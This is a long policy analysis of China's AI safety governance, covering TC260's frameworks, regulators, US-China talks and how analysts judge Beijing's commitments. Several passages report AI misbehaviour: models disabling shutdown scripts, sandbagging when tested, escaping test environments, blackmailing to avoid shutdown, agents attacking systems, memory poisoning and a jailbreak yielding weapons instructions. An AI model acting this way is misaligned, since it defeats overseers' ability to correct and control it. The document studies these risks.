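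Merging the first row with the fourth would create a conflict of interest, because the Shanghai AI Laboratory develops models and has commercial operations. Alibaba would have good reason to worry about giving an unreleased model to a rival, and other countries would doubt results that favoured the laboratory. CAICT has no flagship model to protect, but it answers to the ministry that promotes the industry. A new agency would avoid the laboratory's conflict of interest, but it would have to recruit the same scarce specialists.

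People who attended the Shanghai conference disagree about how much Beijing wants to close the gap. Triolo thinks the argument over whether frontier AI needs dedicated safety institutions "has largely been settled" in China, and that the remaining question is who should do what. Alvin Wang Graylin, writing in the same collection, found regulators still focused on controlling information and paying much less attention to catastrophic misuse or loss of control. They spent time with different people, which may explain much of the disagreement. Triolo wrote mainly about research institutes, and Graylin about regulators and companies. Regulators matter more than research institutes for stopping a release.

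### Who could order a developer to stop?

Suppose the Shanghai AI Laboratory tests an unreleased Chinese model and finds that it can break into a power company's network unaided. Under the laboratory's framework, a model that crosses a red line should be suspended. But the laboratory has no known power to order the suspension, and it would have the model only because the developer shared it voluntarily. Graylin and colleagues found little public evidence that the laboratory could demand models from companies, or that its findings automatically affected regulatory approval.

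What could happen next depends on how the developer planned to use the model.

If the developer wanted to offer the model to the Chinese public as a chatbot, the CAC could decline to accept the filing, or suspend the service if it was already running. Because the rules don't list grounds for refusal, the CAC could rely on a bad test result from the laboratory, but no known rule requires it to ask for one.

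If the developer wanted to publish the weights, the Ministry of Commerce might be able to intervene. In October 2026 Beijing proposed export controls on 23 AI-related technologies, including large language models and agents. On 22 October an account affiliated with state television reported that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered to release models openly and license them abroad, according to ChinaTechNews' *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026). The controls would not cover foreigners who only use a Chinese model through a website or app.

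China's export controls are the closest it has come to a checkpoint for open weights, which the filing system barely touches. However, they govern whether technology can leave the country, and a model can be cleared for export while being dangerous to everyone. Their first use also reassured business. *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use* (Stan, 2026) cites an account that said AI companies could carry on commercialising their products "as usual". Still, Washington's action against Anthropic showed that a government can use a trade power to take a model off the market quickly if it is alarmed enough.

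If the developer kept the model for its own researchers, no AI rule would clearly allow anyone to order it to stop. The police could act if somebody used the model to attack a network, but by then the test would have failed in its purpose.

If regulators could not test a model themselves, its developer would decide whether it was fit for release. According to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026), DeepSeek published a policy on 3 December 2026 that requires separate internal approvals for online services and open-weight releases, and refers to red-line categories from the second version of the Shanghai framework. The framework can evidently influence companies without legal force, but DeepSeek still decides whether its own model has passed.

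The Party leadership could override all of this. It needed no clear legal basis to move against DiDi, and it could order a company to shut down a model the same day. In practice, it would be difficult to get the test result to the leaders in a form they understood and believed. Cai Qi, the fifth-ranking member of the Politburo Standing Committee, sits on the Party commission above the CAC, and Asia Society expects warnings that begin in the CAC's system to reach the top quickly. A laboratory in Shanghai is outside that system and would first have to persuade officials whose agencies also want the model to succeed. In Zhang's account, bad news arrived late in earlier crises for this reason.

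## What has Beijing said and promised about severe AI risks?

Officials are more likely to pass on bad news about a model if the leadership has already told them to watch for it. In April 2025 Xi Jinping called AI's risks "unprecedented" and asked for systems to monitor them and respond to emergencies. Official documents have since become far more specific, and by September 2026 TC260, the national standards committee, was describing models that deceive their testers, refuse to shut down and break into outside computer systems. None of these statements requires a developer to test for such behaviour or to hold back a model that shows it.

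### Xi and the Politburo

The Politburo, a body of about two dozen senior Party leaders, invites experts to study sessions on subjects it considers important. Its April 2025 session on AI was its second on the subject, after one in 2018. Officials across the country learn what Xi wants from his remarks at these sessions. The fullest public record of his April 2025 remarks is a Xinhua report, which several specialists analysed in DigiChina's *Forum*.

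Xi said AI brought "unprecedented development opportunities" but also "unprecedented risks and challenges". He called for systems of "technology monitoring, early risk warning, and emergency response", and for faster work on laws, policies and ethical guidelines. Gabriel Wagner and Jason Zhou of Concordia AI pointed out that Chinese leaders had never before described AI risks as unprecedented. The Xinhua report also had a whole paragraph on safety. Such documents usually include only a sentence or two on the subject, as was the case when the Party's Third Plenum pledged AI safety oversight in 2024.

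Xi did not tie the risks he mentioned to any technology or scenario, so his words could refer to political content and fraud as easily as to a model that escapes human control. Helen Toner of CSET noted that the report did not mention language models, agents or superintelligence, and that the invited expert, Zheng Nanning, came from an older branch of AI research. Wagner and Zhou thought it plausible but unconfirmed that the session had discussed frontier risks.

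An official who ignores Xi's instructions may damage his career, but the instructions impose no duty on companies. Wagner and Zhou also doubted that the speech would speed up work on standards, because the agencies that write them already had detailed plans.

Other statements by top leaders are less specific. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* reported that Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang, one of the Party's seven highest leaders, warned against unrestrained competition in AI at the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2025. In July 2026 Xi attended the World AI Conference in Shanghai for the first time, and Concordia AI listed his participation among the event's key developments for AI safety. His presence showed officials and companies that he cared about the subject, but the conference is also a trade fair for Chinese AI, and attending did not commit him to anything.

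### The government and its ministries

The government's broadest offer to other countries is the 13-point Global AI Governance Action Plan, which it released at the same conference on 26 July 2025. On safety, the plan calls for assessing risks promptly, managing AI according to its level of risk, setting up a testing system, and sharing information about threats and emergencies. It does not bind China or anyone else, and most of it concerns development, infrastructure and help for poorer countries.

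At the 2025 conference, Premier Li Qiang also proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization. Xi repeated the proposal that autumn, but *AI Safety in China* still found few details about it at the time. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* predicted that this organisation would replace CnAISDA, the network of Chinese research institutions, as China's main representative abroad on AI safety.

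On 27 November 2025 the State Council's information office published a white paper on arms control, which warned that risks from combining AI with chemicals that have both civilian and military uses were "increasingly prominent". According to AI Safety in China, this was apparently the first policy document in which the central government itself highlighted that danger. The sections on biological, nuclear and cyber threats did not mention AI. The omission may mean little, because China had just co-hosted a workshop on AI and chemical safety and had an obvious reason to publicise it by singling out chemical risks. A white paper sets out policy but creates no duties for laboratories.

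The ministries have mostly promised future measures, such as the risk control system that the minister of state security called for and the NDRC's comprehensive AI law. The NDRC's promise is the most likely to produce binding duties.

Zhou Hui, a legal scholar at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, has suggested that such a law give the State Council explicit power to suspend the development or deployment of AI that threatens human survival, with strict conditions to prevent abuse. None of the official promises includes such a power.

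### Three versions of the safety framework

TC260's AI Safety Governance Framework is the most detailed official account of severe risks. TC260 has published a new version every September since 2024, under the CAC's guidance. It released the third on 14 September 2026 at the opening of the national cybersecurity week, according to Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026).

| Subject | 1.0 (2024) | 2.0 (2025) | 3.0 (2026) |
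|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | A possible future danger | Human control systems, circuit breakers and "one-click control" | Reported cases of models resisting control; a warning about self-improvement |
| Agents | No separate category | No separate category | A category of their own, and an appendix on managing their risks |
| Open-weight models | Flaws in a base model can pass to models built on it | Criminals can train "malicious models" more easily | Users can remove safeguards, and developers cannot repair every copy |

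TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework v1.0* (2024) listed loss of control last among its ethical risks, after discrimination and changes to the social order. TC260 wrote that AI might one day copy itself, become self-aware and "attempt to seize control from humans". In 2025 it added an appendix on trustworthy AI. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) points out that the appendix began with loss of control and called for humans to keep the final decision at critical stages.

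A year later, TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) included a panel listing dangerous behaviour that the industry had already reported. Some models ignored shutdown orders and altered or disabled the script that would have stopped them. Others noticed they were being tested and deliberately performed worse. Some escaped their test environment to raise their scores and intruded into real systems. The preface also warns that AI has begun to improve itself, and that the speed and direction of progress may exceed what people can foresee or control.

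*Cyberattacks.* The first version covered AI that finds software flaws, writes malicious code or helps design cyber weapons. In the third, TC260 gives cyberattacks their own category and lists three dangers: people with little skill can launch complex attacks by giving instructions in ordinary language, defences that rely on fixed rules may stop working, and an agent pursuing a legitimate task may decide by itself to attack a system that stands in its way. A rule against misuse would not help in the last case, because nobody is misusing the agent.

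*Biological and other weapons.* TC260 warned in 2024 that AI could greatly reduce the skill non-experts need to make and use nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. Its main remedy was to keep sensitive material out of the training data. In 2025 it added that extremists might obtain such knowledge through retrieval-augmented generation, in which a model looks up documents while it answers. That weakens the original remedy, because a model can look up what its developer removed from the training data. Sheehan and Singer called this passage perhaps the Chinese government's most detailed acknowledgement that training a modern AI system involves dual-use knowledge. According to Concordia AI, the CAC raised biological risks again in September 2026, along with loss of control.

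The third version divides the risks of AI agents into four groups: misused identities and permissions, faulty planning, compromised tools and corrupted memory. For example, an agent might act on false instructions that an attacker has planted in its stored notes. Wen Yuheng, a legal scholar, explained the change in CCTV News' *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), saying that since late 2025 models had moved from answering questions to carrying out tasks, so their online actions could now affect the physical world.

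*Open weights.* Sheehan and Singer describe the 2025 text as the first authoritative Chinese discussion of the risks of open-weight models. They found its remedy unsatisfying because it only called for better assessment of the flaws that models inherit from one another. In 2026 TC260 identified the central problem, which is that people can strip out an open model's safeguards and its developer cannot update all the copies. It also criticised closed models for having opaque rules that are hard for outsiders to audit. According to 华侨网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), which carried more of the CCTV interview, the new framework sets red lines for downloading and using open models. People who download a model to misuse it are unlikely to respect those red lines.

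### What stayed voluntary

All three versions are guidance, and a company that ignores them breaks no law. But Wen compared the third version to a ruler that regulators can measure companies against, which gives companies a reason to follow it before they are ordered to.

TC260 can also turn parts of the framework into standards. Four months after the first version, it published a draft plan of the standards needed to carry out the framework. Some of those standards, on labels for AI-generated content, took effect within the year. Ten days after the second version, TC260 invited organisations to help write a standard for grading AI risks. SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* lists five grades, from low to "extremely serious". Sheehan and Singer expect China to convert such guidance into binding tools much faster than the United States does.

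So far, Beijing has turned its promises into rules mainly for familiar problems, such as by requiring labels on AI-generated videos. In 2024 TC260 proposed registering AI systems whose computing and reasoning capacities passed a certain threshold, and requiring safeguards throughout their life cycle. This would have been an important step because it would have covered models before they reached the public. Two years later, the filing rules still set no such threshold.

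Regulators know that testing is a weak point. In CCTV News' *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), Wang Zhiwei, an official at the CAC's data and technology centre, said that China still lacked regular professional tests for contaminated training data, backdoors in open-source components and weak model safeguards. Li Yangchun of the China Academy of Cyberspace Studies described a system in which companies assess themselves, third parties verify the results and regulators carry out spot checks. This would fix many of the problems with self-assessment, but the broadcast gave no timetable and named no agency with the power to impose it.

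TC260 made the innovative development of AI its top priority in both the first and the third version. In the third, it also promised room for trial and error through regulatory sandboxes, in which companies try out new products under supervision.

### CAICT's ranking and the Qiushi essay

Chinese state bodies do not agree on how urgent loss of control is. On 24 November 2025, CAICT, MIIT's think tank, published a report on AI safety that ranked risks by their severity, their likelihood and the maturity of the technology. According to a summary by AI Safety in China, CAICT gave high priority to severe and likely harms that current systems already cause, medium priority to data leaks from chatbots in certain industries, and "medium-low priority" to loss of control over artificial general intelligence, meaning AI as capable as humans across the board. CAICT accepted that the harm from loss of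 control would be very severe, but considered it unlikely in the near term and the technology immature. It recommended long-term monitoring and technical preparation.

This is defensible, since a regulator with few specialists should probably deal first with harms that are already happening. But the likelihood of an event that has never occurred is hard to estimate. CAICT acknowledged a version of this problem two months later in its *人工智能安全治理蓝皮书* (2026), writing that the probability of AI being used for biological or chemical weapons is hard to calculate. Giving a risk less weight because the technology is immature is also questionable when safeguards take years to develop.

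The same later report describes several warning signs. OpenAI's o3 model resisted shutdown in 7 of 100 trials, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail to avoid shutdown in 84% of runs of a safety test. Testers designed these scenarios to provoke bad behaviour, so the figures do not show how often it would happen in normal use, but they make it harder to treat loss of control as a purely distant problem.

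CAICT was more worried about cyberattacks. Alongside the November report, it published tests of 15 open-source coding models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.ai. It rated nine as medium risk and two as high risk, but attached no penalty to a high-risk rating. Non-experts obtained working attack code in 32.7% of attempts, and 9.5% of the outputs could do real harm without any changes.

A year after CAICT's ranking, the Party's main theoretical journal, *Qiushi*, published a much more alarming essay titled *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* (November 2026). It warned that frontier models already showed signs of escaping human constraints, and that an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve themselves ever faster, could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative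 Chinese outlet.

Officials read *Qiushi* to learn which ideas the Party considers acceptable, so the essay makes it safer for them to raise such dangers. But it is not an order and assigns no task to any agency. CAICT made its ranking before the events of 2026 and may have changed its view since. An interviewee in ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?* said in May 2026 that Beijing had put AI safety on the table but "they haven't made up their mind". Documents from the following six months show more concern, but they still do not settle what the state would give up to reduce the danger.

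### The reply to calls for a slowdown

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called on AI companies to slow improvements in their models' capabilities. Elon Musk of xAI and Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed. Two days later a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson, Guo Jiakun, replied that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global AI governance, according to Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only disrupt process of global AI governance* (2026). TC260 published its warning about self-improving AI the same day.

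Guo's published remarks do not mention a slowdown, but most observers took them as a rejection of a coordinated one. Lee (2026) wrote in *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* that the ministry had dismissed the idea and that Chinese state media had called it a "Cold War playbook". Guo was answering a question about Amodei's essay, and Castillo and Chan (2026) report in *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development* that the essay contained more than one proposal. Amodei also warned that a Chinese lead in AI would be a grave danger to the world, and urged the United States to keep restricting sales of advanced chips to China.

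Beijing would have rejected that package even if it had wanted everyone to slow down, because China would have stayed behind while the chip controls remained. The reply is therefore good evidence that China will not accept a slowdown on American terms, but much weaker evidence that it would reject one on equal terms. Guo offered no alternative, calling instead for "open and inclusive development", which is compatible with moving as fast as possible.

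### What the US-China talks produced

In autumn 2025 Xi told President Trump that their countries had "good prospects for cooperation" on AI. During Trump's visit to Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026, the two governments agreed to begin official talks on AI. Asia Society called this a channel rather than a process, since the leaders had endorsed talks without settling how they would work. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the talks could start within four to eight weeks, though according to AI Safety in China that timetable was his own account. On the Chinese side, Fudan University (2026) was hopeful, writing that the visit had moved AI into a more pragmatic framework for dialogue.

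Xi's visit to Washington in late September produced the most concrete results. The White House published a fact sheet announcing two of them:

- a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on risks and benefits, with the next meeting due by November ("super intelligence" is the Trump administration's name for AI)
- a channel through which the two governments can contact each other about AI incidents.

The fact sheet is a written record from only one of the two governments. Neither side agreed to slow anything down. Before the talks, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China felt the same way, but the evidence for China's view is his own statement. Xi said during the visit that AI "must be kept under human control" and called for joint efforts to prevent its misuse.

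An incident channel could be useful even if the two sides barely trust each other. If an American AI agent accidentally broke into a Chinese power company, a quick call might stop Beijing from treating it as a deliberate attack. But a channel does not oblige either government to report an incident, and the White House announcement did not define what counts as an incident.

The two presidents discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details, while the Chinese account included a call to keep AI "always under human control". Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America reported that no written statement released after the talks contained that agreement. Neither government would therefore have a text to cite if the other's military later left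 such a decision to a machine.

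## How do analysts judge whether the commitments are serious?

Many of Beijing's written promises on AI are hard to judge, like a spoken agreement between two presidents. Foreign analysts mostly agree that Chinese leaders worry about AI more than they did in 2022, but disagree about what those leaders fear and what they would give up to prevent it. The best single test of their commitment is the Party's July 2024 promise to set up AI safety oversight. Nearly two and a half years later, China has new standards, expert bodies and a diplomatic network, but no regulator that tests advanced models.

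### Reading the texts

Analysts usually start by asking who issued a text. A decision of the Party's Central Committee outranks a ministry's notice, which outranks a professor's article. Chinese officials use much the same ranking to decide what to act on, so it is a fair guide to which texts will have consequences, although the most authoritative texts also tend to be the vaguest.

Analysts can disagree about how much authority a text carries. After the Party journal *Qiushi* published an essay warning about human survival, Sheehan stressed the journal's authority. Thibodeau (2026), however, cautioned in *Trump on superintelligence* that some readers might take the essay as the journal's own view rather than a shift in policy.

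Officials reuse approved phrases, so analysts also watch for new ones. In *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly*, Sheehan (2024) traced the idea that AI must stay "under human control" from an expert committee of the science ministry in 2021 to an initiative that Xi Jinping announced in October 2023. Xi went further in July 2026, telling the World AI Conference that measures against "loss of control" needed constant improvement. Specialists writing for DigiChina knew of no earlier case of him using the term about AI specifically.

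Even so, they were not sure he meant what safety researchers mean by it, which is roughly an AI system that pursues aims its makers never intended. Chinese leaders had asked for years that AI be "safe/secure, reliable and controllable", but Sheehan thinks they mostly meant national security and China's control over its own technology.

### Law, money and staff

Analysts can check legal force more mechanically, by looking for who has to act, by when, and what happens if they don't. By this test, all three versions of TC260's safety framework are advisory.

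In China, the test can mislead in both directions. The CAC acted against DiDi without a clear legal basis, and companies preparing a filing can hardly ignore a standard that is formally only recommended. Geopolitechs observed that the CAC had not rushed to issue more binding rules after those on generative AI, and was instead maintaining its influence through TC260's annual updates.

Spending and staffing are better evidence of commitment than speeches because they are harder to fake. They are also hard to observe, since the CAC does not publish its budget and any testing by the military or state security would probably be secret. A lack of visible spending is therefore weaker evidence of low commitment in China than it would be in the UK. Even when a grant is public, its purpose may be unclear. *Anquan* can mean either "safety" or "security", so a grant for "AI *anquan*" could pay for research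 on runaway agents or for a better keyword filter.

### Costly signals

An insincere government can make speeches as easily as a sincere one, so scholars of international relations look for *costly signals*. CSET's *Decoding Intentions*, which applies the idea to AI, defines these as statements or actions that would bring the sender political, reputational or financial harm if it failed to follow through. It describes four kinds.

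| Kind | How the cost works | CSET's examples | Closest Chinese step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Breaking a public promise does damage later | Policy statements, votes in international bodies | Xi's calls for human control of AI |
| Sunk costs | The sender pays at the start | Registration of algorithms, testing facilities | Algorithm registry and model filing, mainly for content |
| Installment costs | The sender keeps paying in future | Continuing verification, accounting for chips in data centres | None known for frontier risks |
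| Reducible costs | The sender pays first and may recover the cost | More interpretable models | Safety research at state-backed laboratories |

Judging a government's commitment by the sacrifices it accepts can show how much it wants something, but the method's main weakness is that it doesn't show what the government wants. China's filing system illustrates both points. Some Chinese companies waited months for approval while American rivals released one model after another, so Beijing was plainly willing to put its own industry at a disadvantage. But it did so largely to control what chatbots say.

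Tying hands depends on somebody being able to punish a broken promise. Chinese leaders face no competitive elections, and censors can delete reminders of what those leaders said. Democracies can face the same problem. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, a study of how the United States might reassure its rivals about powerful AI, Patell and Guest (2026) doubted that American voters would punish leaders for breaking a promise to an adversary.

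A speech about frontier risks is weak evidence of sincerity because it requires little sacrifice, so an insincere government that wants to look responsible may give one too. Suppose, for illustration, that an analyst thinks Beijing is equally likely to be sincere or insincere about these risks, and that a sincere government would give the speech with a probability of 90% and an insincere one with a probability of 80%. Hearing the speech should then raise the analyst's confidence in Beijing's sincerity only from 50% to 53%.

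Now suppose regulators hold back a leading company's model because it failed a test for cyberattacks. If a sincere government has a 30% chance of doing this within a given period and an insincere one has a 2% chance, the same analyst should become 94% confident that the government is sincere. If regulators take no such step in that period, confidence should fall only to 42%, because even a sincere government usually wouldn't have acted yet. Inaction is evidence of insincerity, but much weaker evidence than many critics of Beijing suppose.

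Patell and Guest name two further difficulties. Their *type shift* problem is that a government's aims can change after it has sent the signal, because new people take over or the old ones change their minds. This is a serious worry in China, where policy towards internet companies has swung widely. Their *power shift* problem is that a signal sent today is weak evidence of how a state will behave once AI has made it far stronger. China gives up less by promising caution while its models trail the best American ones than it would if a Chinese laboratory were about to take the lead.

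The remaining method is to wait and then compare the promise with what officials did. This is the most convincing test if the promise was clear enough for analysts to tell whether it was broken.

### What became of the Third Plenum pledge

The Third Plenum, a Central Committee meeting held about once every five years, sets the direction of economic and social policy. The decision from the July 2024 meeting included a single clause on AI safety. In the official English version, China was to "institute oversight systems to ensure the safety of artificial intelligence". Sheehan's more literal translation, "Establish an AI safety supervision and regulation system", sounds more like a job for a regulator.

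The clause has almost as much authority as a policy commitment can have. But it competed for attention in a document that contained 300 reforms to complete by 2029, according to ChinaTalk's *Tech Policy at the Third Plenum*.

The clause's position in the document suggests what *anquan* meant here. It appears in a subsection on public security, after food and drug safety and the monitoring of biological hazards, and directly after a call to strengthen cybersecurity. The document discusses generative AI's content in a different section. Sheehan concluded "with confidence" that the clause was not about content, and that the Party meant large-scale threats to the public, comparable to industrial disasters or epidemics. An expert interviewed by the China Media Project, which studies Chinese media and propaganda, called the clause the first direct reference at this level to AI safety in the sense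 of public safety.

The official commentary that followed was less clear. One explainer mentioned employment, privacy and the "norms of international relations". A People's Daily article came much closer to addressing frontier risks, calling for research into "frontier safety technology" and for safe and controllable general-purpose large models.

Later texts kept the promise alive while changing its wording.

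| Date | Text | What it promises |
|---|---|---|
| July 2024 | Third Plenum decision | A system for supervising and regulating AI safety |
| April 2025 | Xi at the Politburo study session | Systems for monitoring, early warning and emergency response |
| August 2025 | State Council opinions on "AI+" | The same three systems |
| October 2025 | Amended Cybersecurity Law, Article 20 | Stronger "risk monitoring and assessment" and "security supervision" |
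| July 2026 | Xi at the World AI Conference | Laws and regulations, plus the same three systems |
| September 2026 | TC260's framework, version 3.0 | To "promote the building" of laws and the same three systems |

The repetition shows that the idea has become settled policy, but also that the work is going slowly. The State Council's *Opinions on Deepening the Implementation of the "Artificial Intelligence+" Initiative* (2025) called for setting up the three systems, and a year later People's Daily cited that document as evidence that China was "accelerating" the construction of its rules. In the newest framework, TC260 still describes the systems as something to build. The emphasis may also have shifted. Monitoring and emergency response help a government notice and react to trouble, whereas a regulator can also refuse permission beforehand.

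The pledge is weaker on legal force because a Central Committee decision binds officials but not companies. The binding rules issued since then cover labels, ethics review and AI companions, but none of them sets up the promised system. Model filing began before the plenum.

As for money and staff, TC260 has created a working group on AI safety, and several state-backed institutes test models. After the plenum, many observers expected a Chinese AI safety institute that would test frontier models domestically. Instead, CnAISDA appeared in February 2025. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* describes it as "more of an engagement platform than a supervision system". An NDRC official has publicly confirmed that the government backs CnAISDA, but that does not establish that it has a budget.

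China has not since made a sacrifice that would show it is serious about frontier risks. There is no public record of a Chinese regulator delaying an important model because it could damage a power grid or help someone make a biological or chemical weapon.

Sheehan named his indicators in August 2024, which makes it easier to compare them with China's later conduct. He would watch whether China created or strengthened institutions for frontier safety, and whether the state laboratories' evaluations became part of the rules for developers. An institution with a role like that of the British and American institutes would be an even stronger sign. China has partly met the test on institutions, but it has not made the laboratories' evaluations a requirement or created a counterpart to Britain's institute.

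The pledge is due by the end of 2029, and less than half the time allowed has passed. Building a testing regime is also harder than writing rules about chatbots. Still, the CAC went from draft to final rules on generative AI in three months when it was in a hurry, and 29 months after the plenum nobody has published even a draft of the supervision system. Officials have probably accepted the goal and started on the easier parts of it.

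### Concordia AI and Carnegie

Concordia AI is the most optimistic of the regular observers. Its *AI Safety in China #26* interprets TC260's working group as a sign of "heightened institutional prioritization" that could speed up national standards. It also reports that CAICT has expanded its safety benchmark to include frontier risks.

Concordia AI also reports reasons for doubt. It publicised CAICT's view that loss of control deserved only medium-to-low priority, and its *Special Edition* on the 2025 World AI Conference states that the implementation of China's global action plan of that year "remains unclear". Concordia's evidence is good for the claim that safety has risen on the agenda, but safety may still give way to higher priorities.

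Researchers connected with Carnegie put more weight on that item. Sheehan found "mounting evidence" in 2024 that China shared the concern about extreme risks, but thought its leaders were at least as worried about falling further behind the United States. The AI Frontiers article, which drew on its writers' earlier study of CnAISDA, concluded that frontier safety was "a secondary priority to AI development and economic growth". It added that relative progress did not prove a high absolute level of concern.

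The same approach led to a more favourable reading of the dispute over slowing AI down. *What Does China Think About an AI Slowdown?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2026) found scepticism in China's technology and policy circles rather than the outright rejection others had seen. The timing of official attacks on the idea supports this reading. In June and July 2026, Sam Altman, executives at Anthropic and more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies said that safety might require slower development. Chinese media covered these statements, but the government did not respond. The official attacks began only in September, after Dario Amodei combined the idea with a call for tighter chip controls on China.

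This fits the view that Beijing objected mainly to the chip controls. Even so, Sheehan and Zhuang write that the wider Chinese community is "in no way embracing" a slowdown.

### The China Media Project and the SCSP

Alex Colville, a researcher at the China Media Project, thinks Western observers are wrong to see Chinese and Western views on AI safety converging. In a 2025 essay, he named Sheehan, Carnegie's Scott Singer and Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark among those observers. His main evidence was the national standard behind the model filing, which puts violations of "core socialist values" at the top of its list of 31 risks.

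Colville also looked at how people close to the standard interpret it. An important body in the drafting process helped write a set of sample test questions that treated advocacy of human rights as a possible threat to state power. He then asked three Chinese chatbots to recommend exchange programmes for preserving Uyghur culture. Two gave only official statements about protecting minorities. The third, Alibaba's Qwen3, suggested some programmes but also praised the government's efforts.

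In a second China Media Project essay, Colville reported that an old, simple trick got models from DeepSeek and Alibaba to explain how to make weapons and drugs, while OpenAI closed the project's accounts after a single such prompt. He asked why a country so devoted to regulating AI lagged on such a basic matter behind the United States, which barely regulates it. He also quoted an official commentary's claim that TC260's 2025 framework would win international trust and so help Chinese AI "to expand globally".

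These findings are strong, but they don't all support the same conclusion. The standard and the chatbots' answers show that political control comes first in the filing system, which almost nobody disputes. The weak safeguards show that the state had not made companies fix them, perhaps because it did not care enough or because it could not test for them. A framework that helps exports may still reflect a sincere concern for safety.

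Colville's most demanding test concerns open-weight models, where safety and national strategy conflict. He argued in late 2025 that Xi's promise of deeper open-source cooperation had made a reversal "an impossibility". Beijing's proposed export controls show that it is more willing to vet models before open release than he expected, though for reasons other than safety. His broader point, that Beijing puts strategy first when the two conflict, has held so far.

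Lee, writing for the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), an American think tank concerned with technological competition, argues that the debate over AI in China is mainly about speed and control, meaning whether the spread of AI weakens the Party's command over information and society. She contrasts this with the American debate about safety and speed, and thinks many people are asking the wrong question about China.

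Her best evidence is the September 2026 essay by Chen Yixin, the minister of state security. Chen listed six kinds of AI risk, including a threat to the security of the political regime, as Rao (2026) noted in *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development*. He began with fake audio and video that hostile forces could use to stir up unrest. He proposed stronger Party leadership, tighter data management and better monitoring, but not slower development.

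A minister of state security can be expected to begin with state security, though, and a science minister might have begun elsewhere. Lee recognises this and sorts the agencies into camps, with state security and the CAC favouring control and the NDRC and MIIT favouring speed. A smaller group around the science ministry, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and some academics worries about frontier risks, but in her view it has far less authority than the others. Her grouping is useful, but it has already needed a correction, because the NDRC, which she places in the "speed" camp, promised comprehensive AI legislation five weeks after her article.

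### Facts, words and standards of proof

The four readings disagree less about the facts than their tone suggests. None disputes that the filing system prioritizes political concerns, that officials now discuss loss of control, or that no agency requires developers to test for it.

Analysts disagree about how much academics influence Chinese AI policy, which matters a great deal because much of the optimistic evidence comes from scientists. Sheehan wrote in 2024 that senior academics often have a stronger voice in policy in China than in the United States. Geopolitechs wrote a year later that many academic debates on AI governance had "limited influence on actual policymaking". Andrew Yao's warnings about human extinction are an early sign of where policy is heading if Sheehan is right, but mainly reflect Yao's own views if Geopolitechs is right. The best-documented case of academic influence,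 the softening of the 2023 rules, shows that officials do listen to scholars, but in that case the scholars wanted fewer burdens on companies.

Analysts disagree about the meaning of *anquan* partly because they read different documents. Sheehan interprets each use in context and concludes that it means public safety in the plenum decision. Colville starts from the standard that companies must satisfy and concludes that it means political security there. Both are right about their own texts, but it would be a mistake to treat the filing as a test for catastrophe or the plenum clause as code for censorship. Lee asks whose control Xi means when he calls for "human control" of AI. A one-party state has little reason to separate humanity's control from its own.

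Analysts disagree most about what would prove that the commitments are serious. Concordia counts new committees, benchmarks and standards. The AI Frontiers article requires more, namely a domestic role for CnAISDA and action that reduces risk. Colville wants models that behave safely and a government that puts safety first when doing so is expensive. Lee looks at which agencies have power. Analysts can therefore disagree about whether a TC260 working group is progress or just paperwork.

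Analysts would probably all be impressed if Beijing stopped a leading company from publishing a model's weights because independent testers had found it dangerous. If that never happens, they might still draw different conclusions. *The surprising reasons China is sceptical of AI safety calls* (Lily Kuo, The Straits Times, 2026) suggests that some of the calm in Beijing comes from trust in the state's power to deal with a rogue AI. The authorities could shut it down, black out the internet and arrest those responsible. A leadership that believes this could be sincere about safety and still see no need for tests before release. It could also be badly wrong, since a blackout in China would not stop copies of a model running abroad.

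### Whose voices reach foreign analysts

Most foreign analysts meet an unrepresentative sample of Chinese experts. Experts who attend international safety workshops, speak English and accept invitations from American researchers are likely to care more about frontier risks than the average official in a provincial industry bureau.

The visitors can also influence what they hear. In *Ahead of Beijing*, Kelly, Beall and Elmgren (2026) describe travelling to China before the May summit to make "the American case" on loss of control. Hosts at such a meeting know what their guests would like them to say, so when the guests report agreement, it is hard to tell whether the hosts already held that view or expressed it to suit their guests.

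Published statements can also understate concern, because an official who fears loss of control may be unable to say so in print before the leadership does. Sheehan and Zhuang report that, in conversation, some influential members of China's AI policy community expressed growing concern about frontier risks and an interest in pacing as one response. Such private remarks may be franker than published ones, but readers cannot check who made them or how many others disagreed.

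Even public remarks can seem more definite abroad than they were in China. Logogram's *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* examined several scientists' comments over the years and found them broadly reasonable but sometimes fuzzy or not fully thought through. An analyst who needs a clear position for a report will be tempted to read one into vague remarks.

Translation also filters the evidence, because the choice of which Chinese documents to translate into English follows foreign interests. After the Third Plenum, for example, two Party publishing houses produced a study guide with a hundred questions and answers, and American translators picked excerpts on subjects such as technology, military reform, supply chains and soft power. Translators will quickly translate a text that mentions human extinction but may never get to a dull notice that funds ten inspectors, although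 the notice might be better evidence of commitment.

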